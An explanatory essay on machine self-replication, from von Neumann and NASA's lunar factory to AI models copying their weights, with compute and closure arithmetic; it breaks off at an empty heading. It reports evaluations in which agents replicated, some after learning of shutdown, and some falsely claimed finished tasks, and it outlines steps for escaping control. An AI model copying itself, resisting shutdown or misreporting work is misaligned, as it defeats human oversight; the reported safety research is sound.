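# Self-replicating AI systems and the hardware limit on copying machines

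## What it means for a machine to copy itself

A self-replicating machine makes a working copy of itself, and the copy can go on to make further copies. Living things do this, and programmers have written short programs that do it inside a computer. In the 1940s, mathematicians and engineers began seriously studying whether a machine of metal and electronics could do it too. Artificial intelligence makes the question more important, because an AI system combines software, which takes almost no effort to copy, with hardware that somebody has to build.

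An AI model is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Copying the file to a second computer takes minutes and costs almost nothing, and the copy behaves just as the original does if that computer has enough compute (the chips, and the processing they do, on which AI models train and run). Copying embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot, also requires a factory to make another body. Each new robot needs its own frame, battery, chips and actuators, the devices that turn energy into movement, such as the motor and gearing in a robot joint.

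### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to copy itself. He explained the idea in his 1949 lectures, which appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), edited by Arthur Burks after von Neumann's death. He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, a "muscle" that contracts, organs that weld and cut, and switches that pass signals along.

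Von Neumann's self-copying machine needs a description, φ(X), which is a chain of parts that encodes the steps for building some machine X. A constructor, A, reads a description, picks the right parts out of the surroundings and builds X. A copier, B, duplicates any description without carrying out its steps. A controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order. The designs of A, B and C don't depend on a particular X, so X can be the machine A + B + C itself.

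1. C starts B, which duplicates the description φ(A + B + C).
2. C starts A, which reads one copy of the description and builds a second A + B + C from the loose parts.
3. C attaches a spare copy of the description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The cycle starts with one machine of the form (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) and ends with two. The constructor, A, uses up the description as it reads, so B has to leave three copies: one for A, one for the offspring and one for the parent. Burks noted that with only two, the parent finishes the cycle without a description and cannot copy itself again.

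The machine uses the same description in two ways. Part A follows it as instructions for building the offspring, and part B copies it as data, without interpreting it. Without B, the offspring would have no description and could not reproduce, and without A, the machine would make copies of the description but build nothing.

The machine needs a copier because the description on its tape cannot include itself. If A had to build the tape along with everything else, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Von Neumann quantified the problem in a later model, where machines occupy squares on a grid. A machine that fills a rectangle of n squares needs a description at least 2n + 12 squares long, so the description of a 10,000-square machine takes up at least 20,012 squares and cannot fit inside it. Copying avoids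 this problem because a copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length.

A machine does not logically need a stored description to copy itself, because it could inspect its own parts instead. Von Neumann objected that inspecting a working machine means stimulating its parts, which then react and change, whereas a tape stays as it is. Later theorists found ways round this. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study that considered a self-replicating factory on the Moon, describes a scheme by Richard Laing in which a machine builds a small analyser that crawls over it, identifies its components one by one and sends back a description. The NASA team still recommended using a stored description as the central strategy for real machines, since most of the alternatives are more complicated.

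Cells use the same arrangement. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) match the description to DNA, the copier to the enzyme DNA polymerase, and the constructor to ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins. A cell interprets its DNA to make proteins and also copies it, without interpreting it, for the next generation. Freitas and Merkle add that the match is incomplete, because cells contain much that von Neumann's machine does not.

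### Copying the description and copying the constructor

Von Neumann's scheme removes the suspicion that machine self-replication is paradoxical, but it leaves most of the engineering undone. He acknowledged that by taking the parts as given he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-20th century, compares his machine to a Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego. Such a kit can copy itself from loose bricks, but someone has to supply them. Von Neumann also left out fuel, energy and any means of self-maintenance.

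In these terms, copying an AI model is the copying step alone. The weights are the description, ordinary file-copying software does the work of B, and an existing computer takes the constructor's role, though it constructs nothing. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that a general-purpose computing machine can take the description of another machine and behave as that machine would, and this is what the computer does with the weights. *From Idea to Reality* identifies this as the point where von Neumann departed from Turing, because the output of von Neumann's machine consists of the same materials as the machine itself. An AI model that copies its own weights to a new computer has replicated as software, without adding to the number of computers.

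A virus is a fair comparison. It has no metabolism and no machinery for reading DNA, as NASA explains, so it can multiply only inside a cell whose machinery reads the viral DNA and makes new virus particles. Most of the complexity is in the host, so viruses multiply quickly but depend on a supply of hosts.

Physical replication also requires building a new constructor, which is probably much harder than copying the instructions. The NASA team estimated that the full instructions for a lunar factory that could build a second factory from raw soil would take up no more than about 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. This is a rough estimate for a factory that nobody had designed in detail, but even if the instructions were a hundred times longer, they would still be far easier to copy than the furnaces.

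### What counts as self-replication

How much a machine must do before it counts as self-replicating is partly a matter of convention. The NASA team imagined a row of finished robots, each lacking a single fuse. The first working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which makes a second working robot. At the other extreme, the team imagined a machine that could build a copy of itself from a plasma of mixed atoms. They counted both as replication and distinguished them by how much order the surroundings already contain. People fall somewhere in between. The team estimated that specifying every atom in a 100 kg body would take about 10²⁸ bits, while the human genome holds about 10¹⁰, and the order already present on Earth makes up the difference.

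Self-copying by laboratory robots is still limited. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a module with a battery, a small computer, docking magnets and two servo-driven joints. A person steered a robot made of five such modules until it had picked up five loose ones, which folded into shape and then broke away as a second robot of the same form. The team reports one successful run for this body and one for a smaller body of three modules. It has not yet tested whether the new robot can produce a third, so the second half of the definition remains open. The new robot's actuators were also all ready-made.

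Some researchers accept ready-made parts. Gregory Chirikjian and Jackrit Suthakorn of Johns Hopkins University, whose definition Freitas and Merkle quote, require only that a robot assemble an exact copy of itself from passive components. *Evolution of Things* (2011) uses a stricter definition, under which a system must also reproduce the basic elements, and describes this as unsolved even in principle at the time. The stricter definition is the useful one for asking how fast machines could multiply, because robots that assemble robots from purchased modules can increase only as fast as an outside factory supplies the modules.

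Several processes, including self-assembly, are easy to confuse with self-replication. In self-assembly, independent parts form a larger structure without central control, as some molecules do when they crystallize. Smith, Turney and Ewaschuk (2002), in *Self-Replicating Machines in Continuous Space with Virtual Physics*, point out that neither process implies the other. The assembled structure may be unlike anything that was there before, and a replicator may work under central control, as von Neumann's does. Growing crystals do produce more of themselves, but von Neumann excluded them by requiring that a self-reproducing system be able to pass on random changes. In his scheme, a change to the description can reappear in every later generation, though a change in the part that describes A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile.

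The *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) defines self-repair as detecting a failed module, ejecting it and replacing it with a spare. This doesn't increase the number of machines, but the survey calls self-reproduction the ultimate form of self-repair. That is reasonable because a system that can replace any of its parts, including the parts that do the replacing, has most of what it needs to build a second system.

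In ordinary mass production, unlike self-replication, the product is a different kind of thing from the producer. NASA records an old objection to machine replication, which is that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars can make an assembly line.

### Why the replicating unit is a system of machines

A car cannot copy itself, but steelworks, toolmakers, power stations and construction firms together produce new car assembly lines, at present with a great deal of human labour. Freitas and Merkle observe that a factory that could make and assemble all of its own parts would be self-replicating even if no single machine inside it could copy itself. Each machine could do a different job, such as cutting metal or melting it.

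A lone robot that copied itself from raw materials would have to carry the equivalent of a furnace, a lathe and a chip plant. Von Neumann also expected a self-copying machine to be large. He argued that a machine below some minimum complexity can make only things simpler than itself, while one above it can make its equal or better. For machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed that the minimum would be in the millions of parts, though he admitted that he had no good estimate.

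NASA's team chose a factory as the thing to replicate. Their plan began with a 100-ton seed, the first set of machines from which a replicating system grows. The seed would use lunar materials to expand until it could build another complete factory.

In January 1981 the robot maker Fanuc opened a plant in Japan where robots made other robots with very little human intervention. Freitas and Merkle report that the plant lost money and closed, and that a successor opened in 1998 in which a two-armed robot assembles smaller ones. They call the robots there "effectively, self-replicating", which seems generous, because the robots need a supply of finished parts and a second factory needs much besides robots. Engineers use the word closure for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a system supplies for itself. That share depends heavily on what is counted as part of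 the system. A robot arm alone gets nearly everything from outside, but much less comes from outside if the system includes the whole Fanuc plant and its suppliers.

### Doubling time

The usual measure of how fast a replicating system grows is its doubling time, the time a population of machines, or an economy's physical output, takes to double. If a population starts at N₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it numbers

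N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/d).

At workshops held between 1978 and 1980, the Space Studies Institute, an American research group, considered partly self-replicating lunar factories with a doubling time of 90 days, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. One such factory would become two after 90 days, 16 after 360 and 1,024 after 900. After 1,800 days, just under five years, there would be more than a million.

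Nearly all of that growth comes from copies that make copies. If the original factory still built a new one every 90 days, but the new ones could make only other goods, there would be 21 factories after 1,800 days.

The formula holds only while the doubling time, d, stays the same. This requires every machine to keep working and the supply of materials, energy and sites to keep pace with the population. When any of these supplies runs short, d increases. The number of running copies of an AI model can double in minutes while idle computers are available to run them. Once those computers are all busy, the number can double only as fast as the world's compute does, unless each copy needs less compute than before.

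## How an AI model is copied and what each copy needs to run

The size of a model's file depends on how many parameters the model has, parameters being the individual numbers that make up the weights, and on how much space each one takes. One byte per parameter is common, although some developers use two bytes for more precision or half a byte to save space. At one byte each, a model with 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 27 GB. A byte is eight bits, so a link that carries one gigabit per second moves the file in

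27 × 8 ÷ 1 = 216 seconds, or about 3.6 minutes.

The most capable models, usually called frontier models, are far larger. Some likely have 5 trillion parameters or more, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At one byte per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters is 5 TB, which takes about 67 minutes to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second.

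| Model | File size | 100 Mbit/s (home broadband) | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 27 GB | 36 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 5 trillion parameters | 5 TB | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes |

These are best cases, because real connections rarely run at full speed for hours. Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention.

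If every computer that holds the 27 GB file copies it to another computer every 3.6 minutes, there are 1,024 copies after ten rounds, or 36 minutes. The supporting software, which loads the weights and lets the model issue commands, is usually much smaller than the weights, so it adds little to these times.

### What a running copy uses

A model stored on a disk does nothing until a computer loads it into memory and runs it. The model produces output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the processors read weights from memory and do arithmetic with them.

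Memory is the first constraint. The Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has 80 GB of memory. One H100 can hold the 27 GB model, but the 5 TB model needs at least 63 for its weights alone.

The model also needs memory for its context, the record of what it has read and written so far. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use come from stored context, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Storing the context means the processors don't have to process it again, but it takes up memory. Memory is already scarce, and the memory maker Micron expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

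Many agents can share one set of weights, which makes running them much cheaper. The reason lies in how long each step takes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, by a research organisation that tracks AI and its hardware, approximates the time for a step as

t = max(t_compute, t_memory),

where t_compute is the time the arithmetic takes and t_memory is the time needed to read the data from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so it needs 8 milliseconds to go through 27 GB of weights. The arithmetic for one token comes to about two operations per parameter, or 54 billion operations. At the chip's peak of roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, that takes 0.027 milliseconds. A chip serving one agent would therefore spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. It can instead use each pass through the weights to produce a token for every one of a large group of agents,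 up to about 300 before the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In practice, the agents' contexts usually fill the memory sooner.

"A copy" can mean either a set of weights loaded into memory (an installation) or a single agent working from those weights. One installation can run hundreds of agents.

An installation also needs electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips do, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because of the servers, networking and cooling around them. If the 5 TB model runs on 100 H100s, which leaves 3 TB for context, the installation would draw about 140 kW. That would supply about 110 average American homes, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which equates 1.9 gigawatts with the use of about 1.5 million such homes.

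Rent is the larger expense. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put the cost of renting AI compute at $10–13 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, a single H100 running the 27 GB model costs $14,000–18,000 a year. The 100-chip installation costs $1.4–1.8 million a year for as long as the copy runs, whereas the transfer took about an hour and cost almost nothing.

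### The ceiling on simultaneous copies

The largest number of copies that can run at once is the available compute divided by the compute each copy needs:

N_max = C ÷ c.

Analysts usually measure C in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations by that of an H100, so a Google chip with 2.3 times the H100's rate counts as 2.3. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, with the rest not yet installed.

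With C at 16 million, the world's AI chips could run 160,000 installations of the 5-trillion-parameter model at 100 chips each, or 16 million installations of the 27-billion-parameter model at one chip each, if they did nothing else. These figures are rough because an H100-equivalent measures arithmetic, while the number of installations depends mostly on memory, and newer chips often have more memory for the same amount of arithmetic.

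For agents, the calculation needs one more step. If an installation has memory M, its weights take up W and each agent's context takes up k, then it can hold

n = (M − W) ÷ k

agents. With 8 TB of memory, 5 TB of weights and, purely for illustration, 10 GB of context per agent, n is 300. The world's 160,000 installations could then hold 48 million agents. If each agent needed 50 GB, the total would fall below 10 million. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* makes the estimate more carefully, using memory supply and measured performance. It finds that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models.

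The number of agents differs from the number of human workers they could replace. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that the company has enough compute for about 7 million workers. It notes that an older method, which divides the company's compute by a guess at the processing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. The brain figure, 10¹⁵ operations per second, is very uncertain, and current models are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so neither estimate is very reliable. Forecasters have still tended to expect large populations. *Counting AGIs* collects predictions, including one by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that soon after AI matched people in general ability, there would be enough chips for perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

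The number of copies that the world's AI chips could run is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. If the number of H100-equivalents in operation kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 42 million at the end of 2026, enough for 420,000 installations of the larger model.

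Capacity for agents grew faster because the newest chips improved most in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch's index of this capacity measures how many requests a chip can serve at once when each already has a context of 262,000 tokens in memory. By this measure, according to the Russian summary *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s, although its lead in raw arithmetic is much smaller. When Epoch checked the index against a real model, the GB300 reached about half the calculated rate. Epoch expects growth to slow, partly because the next Nvidia generation should bring only a 2.2-fold gain per chip.

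The other term in the formula, c, can also change. Developers keep getting the same performance from smaller models, and Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The same chips could therefore run more copies of a model with today's abilities next year. The maximum number of copies of the best model available at the time rises more slowly if developers use the savings to make that model larger.

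### Whether models can do the copying themselves

The process described so far is the same whether a person or the model does the copying. An engineer can start a thousand copies with a few commands, and companies do this every day. Replication by the model itself is harder to stop, because the copies may end up on computers that nobody responsible for the model knows about. Several AI developers count self-replication among the most serious risks.

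The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, is a set of tests for this. The institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, worked backwards from the outcome and concluded that an AI agent would need four capabilities:

- obtaining its own weights from the place where its developer keeps them
- obtaining resources, either money or compute
- getting copies of itself running on new computers
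- persisting on those computers for long periods without coming back under human control

The tests consist of 86 tasks in 20 families, all run in isolated environments with simulated versions of outside services where possible. In one family, the agent has to open an account with a cloud-computing company. In another, it has to start a copy of itself on a second machine, and the test then checks whether that copy can do the same. The definition of self-replication requires copies that can copy themselves, which the budding robots have not yet produced.

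*RepliBench* tested five frontier models and concludes that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is a lenient standard. A model that completes a task on only 7% of its attempts would score 52%, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. This standard is reasonable for a safety test, because an agent in the real world could keep trying, but a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model was reliable.

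Models did well on tasks with clear steps, such as renting suitable cloud computers or making a cryptocurrency payment. They failed the identity check completely, which would have kept them out of most of the banking system. They also struggled to set up copies that kept running. The institute saw some models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, or refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, so some scores may understate what the models could do.

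RepliBench tests the component tasks of self-replication separately, so a model that can do all of them might still fail to put them together, particularly against real defences. A model that cannot do these tasks probably can't replicate on its own.

Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so its figures probably understate what the best models can do now. The institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

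A group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process instead of its components. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) counted a trial as a success if the AI system created a running copy of itself that responded to requests and did not depend on the original. They used models whose weights anyone can download. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, a program that calls the model over the internet can copy itself, but every copy stops working if the company switches off the model.

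Researchers gave each of 32 AI systems ten trials, telling it to replicate and letting it work out the steps. Eleven succeeded at least once. The smallest successful model had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% (one success in ten trials) at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

The result differs from RepliBench's mainly because the task was easier. The researchers supplied a target machine that the system could already reach, and both the original and the copy ran in isolated environments on a physical server in the laboratory. The system did not have to find money, pass an identity check or keep its copy running for weeks. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of one of the group's earlier papers, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the systems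 copied themselves and adapted when something went wrong, but says they fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation set by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction, after learning during another task that people intended to shut it down. They designed this scenario for the experiment, so the result shows that the behaviour is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

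In two 2026 experiments, AI agents spread between deliberately vulnerable test machines. Clark covered one experiment in *Import AI 467*. In the other, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to Live Science.

### Small models on cheap devices

A frontier model needs a data centre, which its owner can shut down. Small open models could run in many more places, and in October 2026 Anthropic published a study of how basic their hardware could be. Its researchers, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in all, and ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. Each box has 4 GB of memory, far too little for the whole model, so each one held two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and passed its results to the next box.

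The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens per second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). At that speed, a 400-word answer takes more than 20 minutes, and a full day yields about 34,000 tokens, fewer than an agent can easily use on a single programming task. In another test, an AI model got inference (running a model) to work on eight of nine types of hardware, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic* (2026). A device's lack of memory may therefore be a bigger obstacle than its unfamiliarity.

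The study tested copying separately, on eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open model to complete the whole sequence, reaching all eight devices in four of five trials. It is much larger than the model on the TV boxes. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. However, Nolan reports that they improved at one step when earlier copies left notes for later ones, with success rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

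The smallest model that can replicate (Anthropic's "floor") is still larger than the largest model that cheap devices can run (its "ceiling"), but Anthropic forecasts that the two will soon meet. If small models keep improving at their past rate, one should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) says that Anthropic expects small models able to spread their own weights to follow soon after. Anthropic expects such a system to spread slowly, with the number of devices doubling every few days, but to be hard to remove because there would be no central point to switch off. It also allows for quite different outcomes. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers describing both a slow "digital slime mold" spread over insecure devices and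 a powerful model that breaks into data centres or cheats people out of computing credits.

Critics objected mostly to the copying test. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, that the researchers instructed the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, noted that the TV boxes were extremely slow and that the capable model ran on separate servers, as Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) reports. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work technically interesting but told Reuters that running a model on cheap televisions is no great threat in itself. Zhengxiong Li of the University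 of Colorado Denver was more worried. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* quotes him, and he thinks an AI worm that doesn't depend on a central service would be considerably harder to stop.

The objections about access are fair, and Anthropic had already raised the main one itself by describing its result as an upper bound on real-world success. But they don't affect the hardware finding. Nobody disputes that the model ran on the machines, only how much that matters when no model in the study could both run on them and spread. The forecast extends a trend, which is weaker evidence than either experiment, though a few more months should show whether it was right.

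Even if the forecast is correct, the copies would still run slowly. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly Android TV boxes, grew to more than two million. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could hold about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. If each group worked on one task at a time, the network would produce about 52,000 tokens per second. If every box in a group worked on a different task at the same time, the total might be 15 times higher, at 780,000. By the arithmetic above, an H100 running a model of about this size could in theory produce 37,000 tokens per second. About 20 H100s at their theoretical peak, or perhaps a hundred in practice, would match even the higher total.

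### Copies fill the hardware that exists

None of these systems built a computer. The Fudan systems moved onto machines that the researchers had prepared, and Anthropic's TV boxes came from a shop. A copy of a model takes up memory and processor time that was either idle or in use for other work, which the copy then displaces.

Most of the hardware already belongs to companies that plan to use it. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. A model could rent some of it, as the agents in RepliBench did in simulation, and a model that earned money could pay for more. Its payments might even encourage manufacturers to expand. But factories would still have to make the extra chips, because the copying software doesn't produce hardware.

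Copying a model is also far faster than making the hardware to run it. If the 27 GB model started on one computer and the number of copies doubled every 3.6 minutes, it would need 24 doublings to reach 16 million H100s, about what the world's stock of compute amounted to at the end of 2025. With perfect connections and no resistance from the owners, that would take less than an hour and a half. After that, if each copy still needed one H100, the next doubling would have to wait for the stock of compute to double. At 2.6-fold growth a year, that takes a little under nine months, about 100,000 times longer than copying the file.

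## How much of itself a machine can make

A self-copying AI model could fill the world's idle computers within hours, but it would then have to wait for people to make more unless it could build its own hardware. A system's closure is how much of its own hardware it can make. The parts it cannot make are called imported parts, and the system cannot finish a copy until they arrive.

### What a replicator has to supply

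Materials closure means that a system can get every chemical element and compound it needs from its surroundings. Parts closure means that it can turn those materials into every component it contains. NASA proposed testing this by imagining the whole factory taken apart, down to the last screw, and asking whether the factory could have made each piece. Energy closure means that the system generates enough power of the right kind to run the process, and information closure means that it controls all the work without direction from people or outside computers.

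A system can have one kind of closure without the others. Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, begun in 1918, turned iron ore, coal and rubber into finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with making and assembling nearly all the parts of a car. But the plant did not build copies of itself, and people ran it.

An entire industrial economy can make more of itself than a single machine can, because its factories come from other factories. Freitas and Merkle take this as proof that full closure in materials and parts is possible, at least with people supplying the control. Nobody knows how small a system can be and still achieve full closure, as the NASA team said in its report.

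The difficulty is that filling one gap tends to open others. A factory that cannot make its own bearings needs a grinding machine, and the grinding machine has a spindle, an abrasive wheel and sensors that the factory may not be able to make either. NASA's team gave a condition for this process to end. Suppose a factory starts with P kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, r further kinds that are not yet on the list. The full list is then

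P(1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = P ÷ (1 − r), if r is less than 1.

If the list starts with 1,000 kinds of part, it ends at 2,000 when r is 0.5 and at 10,000 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory cannot reach closure. Designers can lower r by using the same few standard parts and processes everywhere.

It can be hard to tell whether a real factory has closure, even from a list of its products. Freitas and Merkle describe a company, Science Network, that marketed small factories in shipping containers. It designed a $3.2 million assembly plant to make more than 700 kinds of these factories, including one for forging ball bearings. Freitas and Merkle could not find out whether the small factories were enough to build a second assembly plant, though they thought it plausible.

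A factory that can make every part also has to make enough of each, fast enough. An earlier design by Freitas could extract from asteroid material all 84 elements that industry commonly uses, but it would have taken 500 years to copy itself.

### Why a high percentage can mislead

Engineers usually measure closure by mass. NASA's report cites figures of 90–96% from earlier studies of space factories that made other products and did not replicate themselves. These figures are not estimates for the report's own lunar factory.

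The National Space Society describes a factory of this type that would produce about 100,000 tons a year, mostly parts for solar power satellites. About 4,400 tons of that would come from Earth, so the closure by mass is 95.6%. Assembling the satellites would take another 3,400 tons of components from Earth, which lowers the lunar share of the finished satellites to about 90%. The imports are either materials that nobody has found on the Moon or components too difficult to make in space.

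The missing few per cent therefore consists of whatever was hardest for the designers to make or find. Freitas and Merkle list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, and call them "vitamin parts" because the human body also needs small amounts of substances that it cannot make. Most of these parts are light, so leaving them out barely changes a figure based on mass.

Chips are the extreme case. Freitas and Merkle quote a reviewer named Friedman, who observed that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips. They put the ratio at roughly 35,000 to 1. A system that made its own chips would need tons of extra machinery to save ounces of imports, and that machinery has hard-to-make parts of its own. Friedman also pointed out that 96% closure cuts the material to be carried to the Moon by a factor of 25. Closure by mass is a good guide to how much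 must be shipped, but a poor guide to whether the system can manage without shipments. A system with 99.9% closure still can't finish a single working copy if the missing 0.1% is its chips and the deliveries stop.

Other designers also import the parts that are difficult to make. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes a spacecraft that would copy most of its structure but carry circuitry, power cables, laser optics and the electrical parts of actuators from Earth. Machines that could print these parts would be too large and complicated to take along.

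Alex Ellery instead tries to design a replicator that needs no chips. It would 3D-print its own electric motors and use vacuum tubes in place of transistors. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) concludes that, in general, closure favours simple technology over sophisticated technology, though even this approach needs some asteroid material as well as lunar soil for full physical closure. Vacuum tubes might be good enough to control a furnace or a digger, but they could not practically run a modern AI model. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the same number of tubes drawing one watt each would need 80 gigawatts.

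Freitas and Merkle expect the problem to be much smaller for machines built atom by atom. They consider a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a molecular arm with about four million atoms but only about 50 parts. If it could place a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass in about four seconds. The arm exists only as a design, but the calculation shows why having few parts matters.

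### NASA's lunar factory

According to Freitas and Merkle, the team in NASA's 1980 summer study aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, with chips made on the Moon. This was a harder target than that of the earlier work, and the team had about ten weeks.

The team assumed a seed of 100 metric tons and a replication time of one year rather than deriving them from the design. A hundred tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, it lay between the figures in earlier studies, and NASA's former head had already mentioned it in public. Some of the equipment would also not work properly if it were much smaller. The team then estimated the mass of each subsystem to check whether the total was near 100 tons.

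| Subsystem | What it does | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | extracts elements from lunar soil | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | generates electricity | 22 |
| Paving robots | melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | puts parts together and keeps the factory running | 6.1–7.2 |
| Mining robots | dig and haul soil | 4.4 |
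| Central computer | controls the factory | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | guide the mobile robots | 1 |
| Fabrication | casts and finishes parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Total | | 63.1–145.6 |

The range includes 100 tons, which the team took as tentative evidence that the factory was feasible. However, the low estimate for the whole fabrication sector is 137 kg, so it can't include the chip plant, which an appendix puts at 7 tons. Adding the plant would bring the low total to about 70 tons, which is still consistent with the 100-ton figure. The 7-ton estimate came from a private communication and refers to 1980 chips.

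Mining robots would first dig up soil and carry it to the chemical plant, where hydrofluoric acid would help to separate out the metals. A casting robot would make plaster moulds for aluminium parts, a laser would trim the parts that needed it, and other robots would assemble them. The team guessed that an average part would weigh 0.1 kg, so a 100-ton factory would have about a million parts. If the casting robot made 100 parts at a time, it would have to finish a batch every 52 minutes for a year, or about one mould every half-minute.

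#### Materials

To measure materials closure, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process for each ton of new factory. For any one element, this extraction ratio is

R = O ÷ (E × I),

where O is the fraction of the factory's mass that consists of the element, I is the fraction of the soil that does, and E is the share that the chemical plant manages to recover. Lunar soil contains about 104 parts per million of carbon. If the factory were 0.4% carbon, and the plant recovered 93% of the carbon in the soil, R would be 0.004 ÷ (0.93 × 0.000104), or about 41. One batch of soil can yield many elements, so the element with the highest ratio decides how much soil the factory needs.

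The last few per cent of closure also takes most of the raw material. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process 2,984 tons of soil for every ton of new factory. The team cut its own list to 18 elements, which brought the ratio down to 45. In both cases, closure passed 90% at a ratio between 2 and 14. For a 100-ton copy, the first 90% therefore takes at most 1,400 tons of soil, while full closure takes 4,500 tons with 18 elements and almost 300,000 with 84.

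The detailed plan used a ratio of 40, slightly less than the 45 that full closure required, and its tightest constraint was hydrogen. Processing 4,000 tons of soil a year would yield only about 200 kg of hydrogen. The factory needed 95% of that for water, acids and ammonia, which left 5% for leaks and other losses. The team acknowledged that a major leak could endanger the whole system and that the factory might need small deliveries of hydrogen from Earth. A factory on Earth could get hydrogen easily but would still have the same trouble with chips and bearings.

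#### Parts

The study did not establish parts closure, which would have required a list of every part in the factory and a way to make each one. The team expected this to take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. They argued instead that most machines consist of the same familiar components and that the factory's casting and laser equipment could make them. Their examples include bolts, shafts, springs, pipes and wire, but no ball bearings, sensors or chips.

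Precision is a particular problem, because to copy itself a factory has to make parts as accurate as the ones in its own tools. The plaster moulds would be accurate to about 0.1 mm on small parts, and the laser could do better. But the laser's own mirrors need a very accurate surface. One adviser suggested that a laser could finish a roughly cut mirror well enough for use in another laser. The team thought this was promising but could not yet say whether the factory could make and assemble a complete laser.

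#### Energy and control

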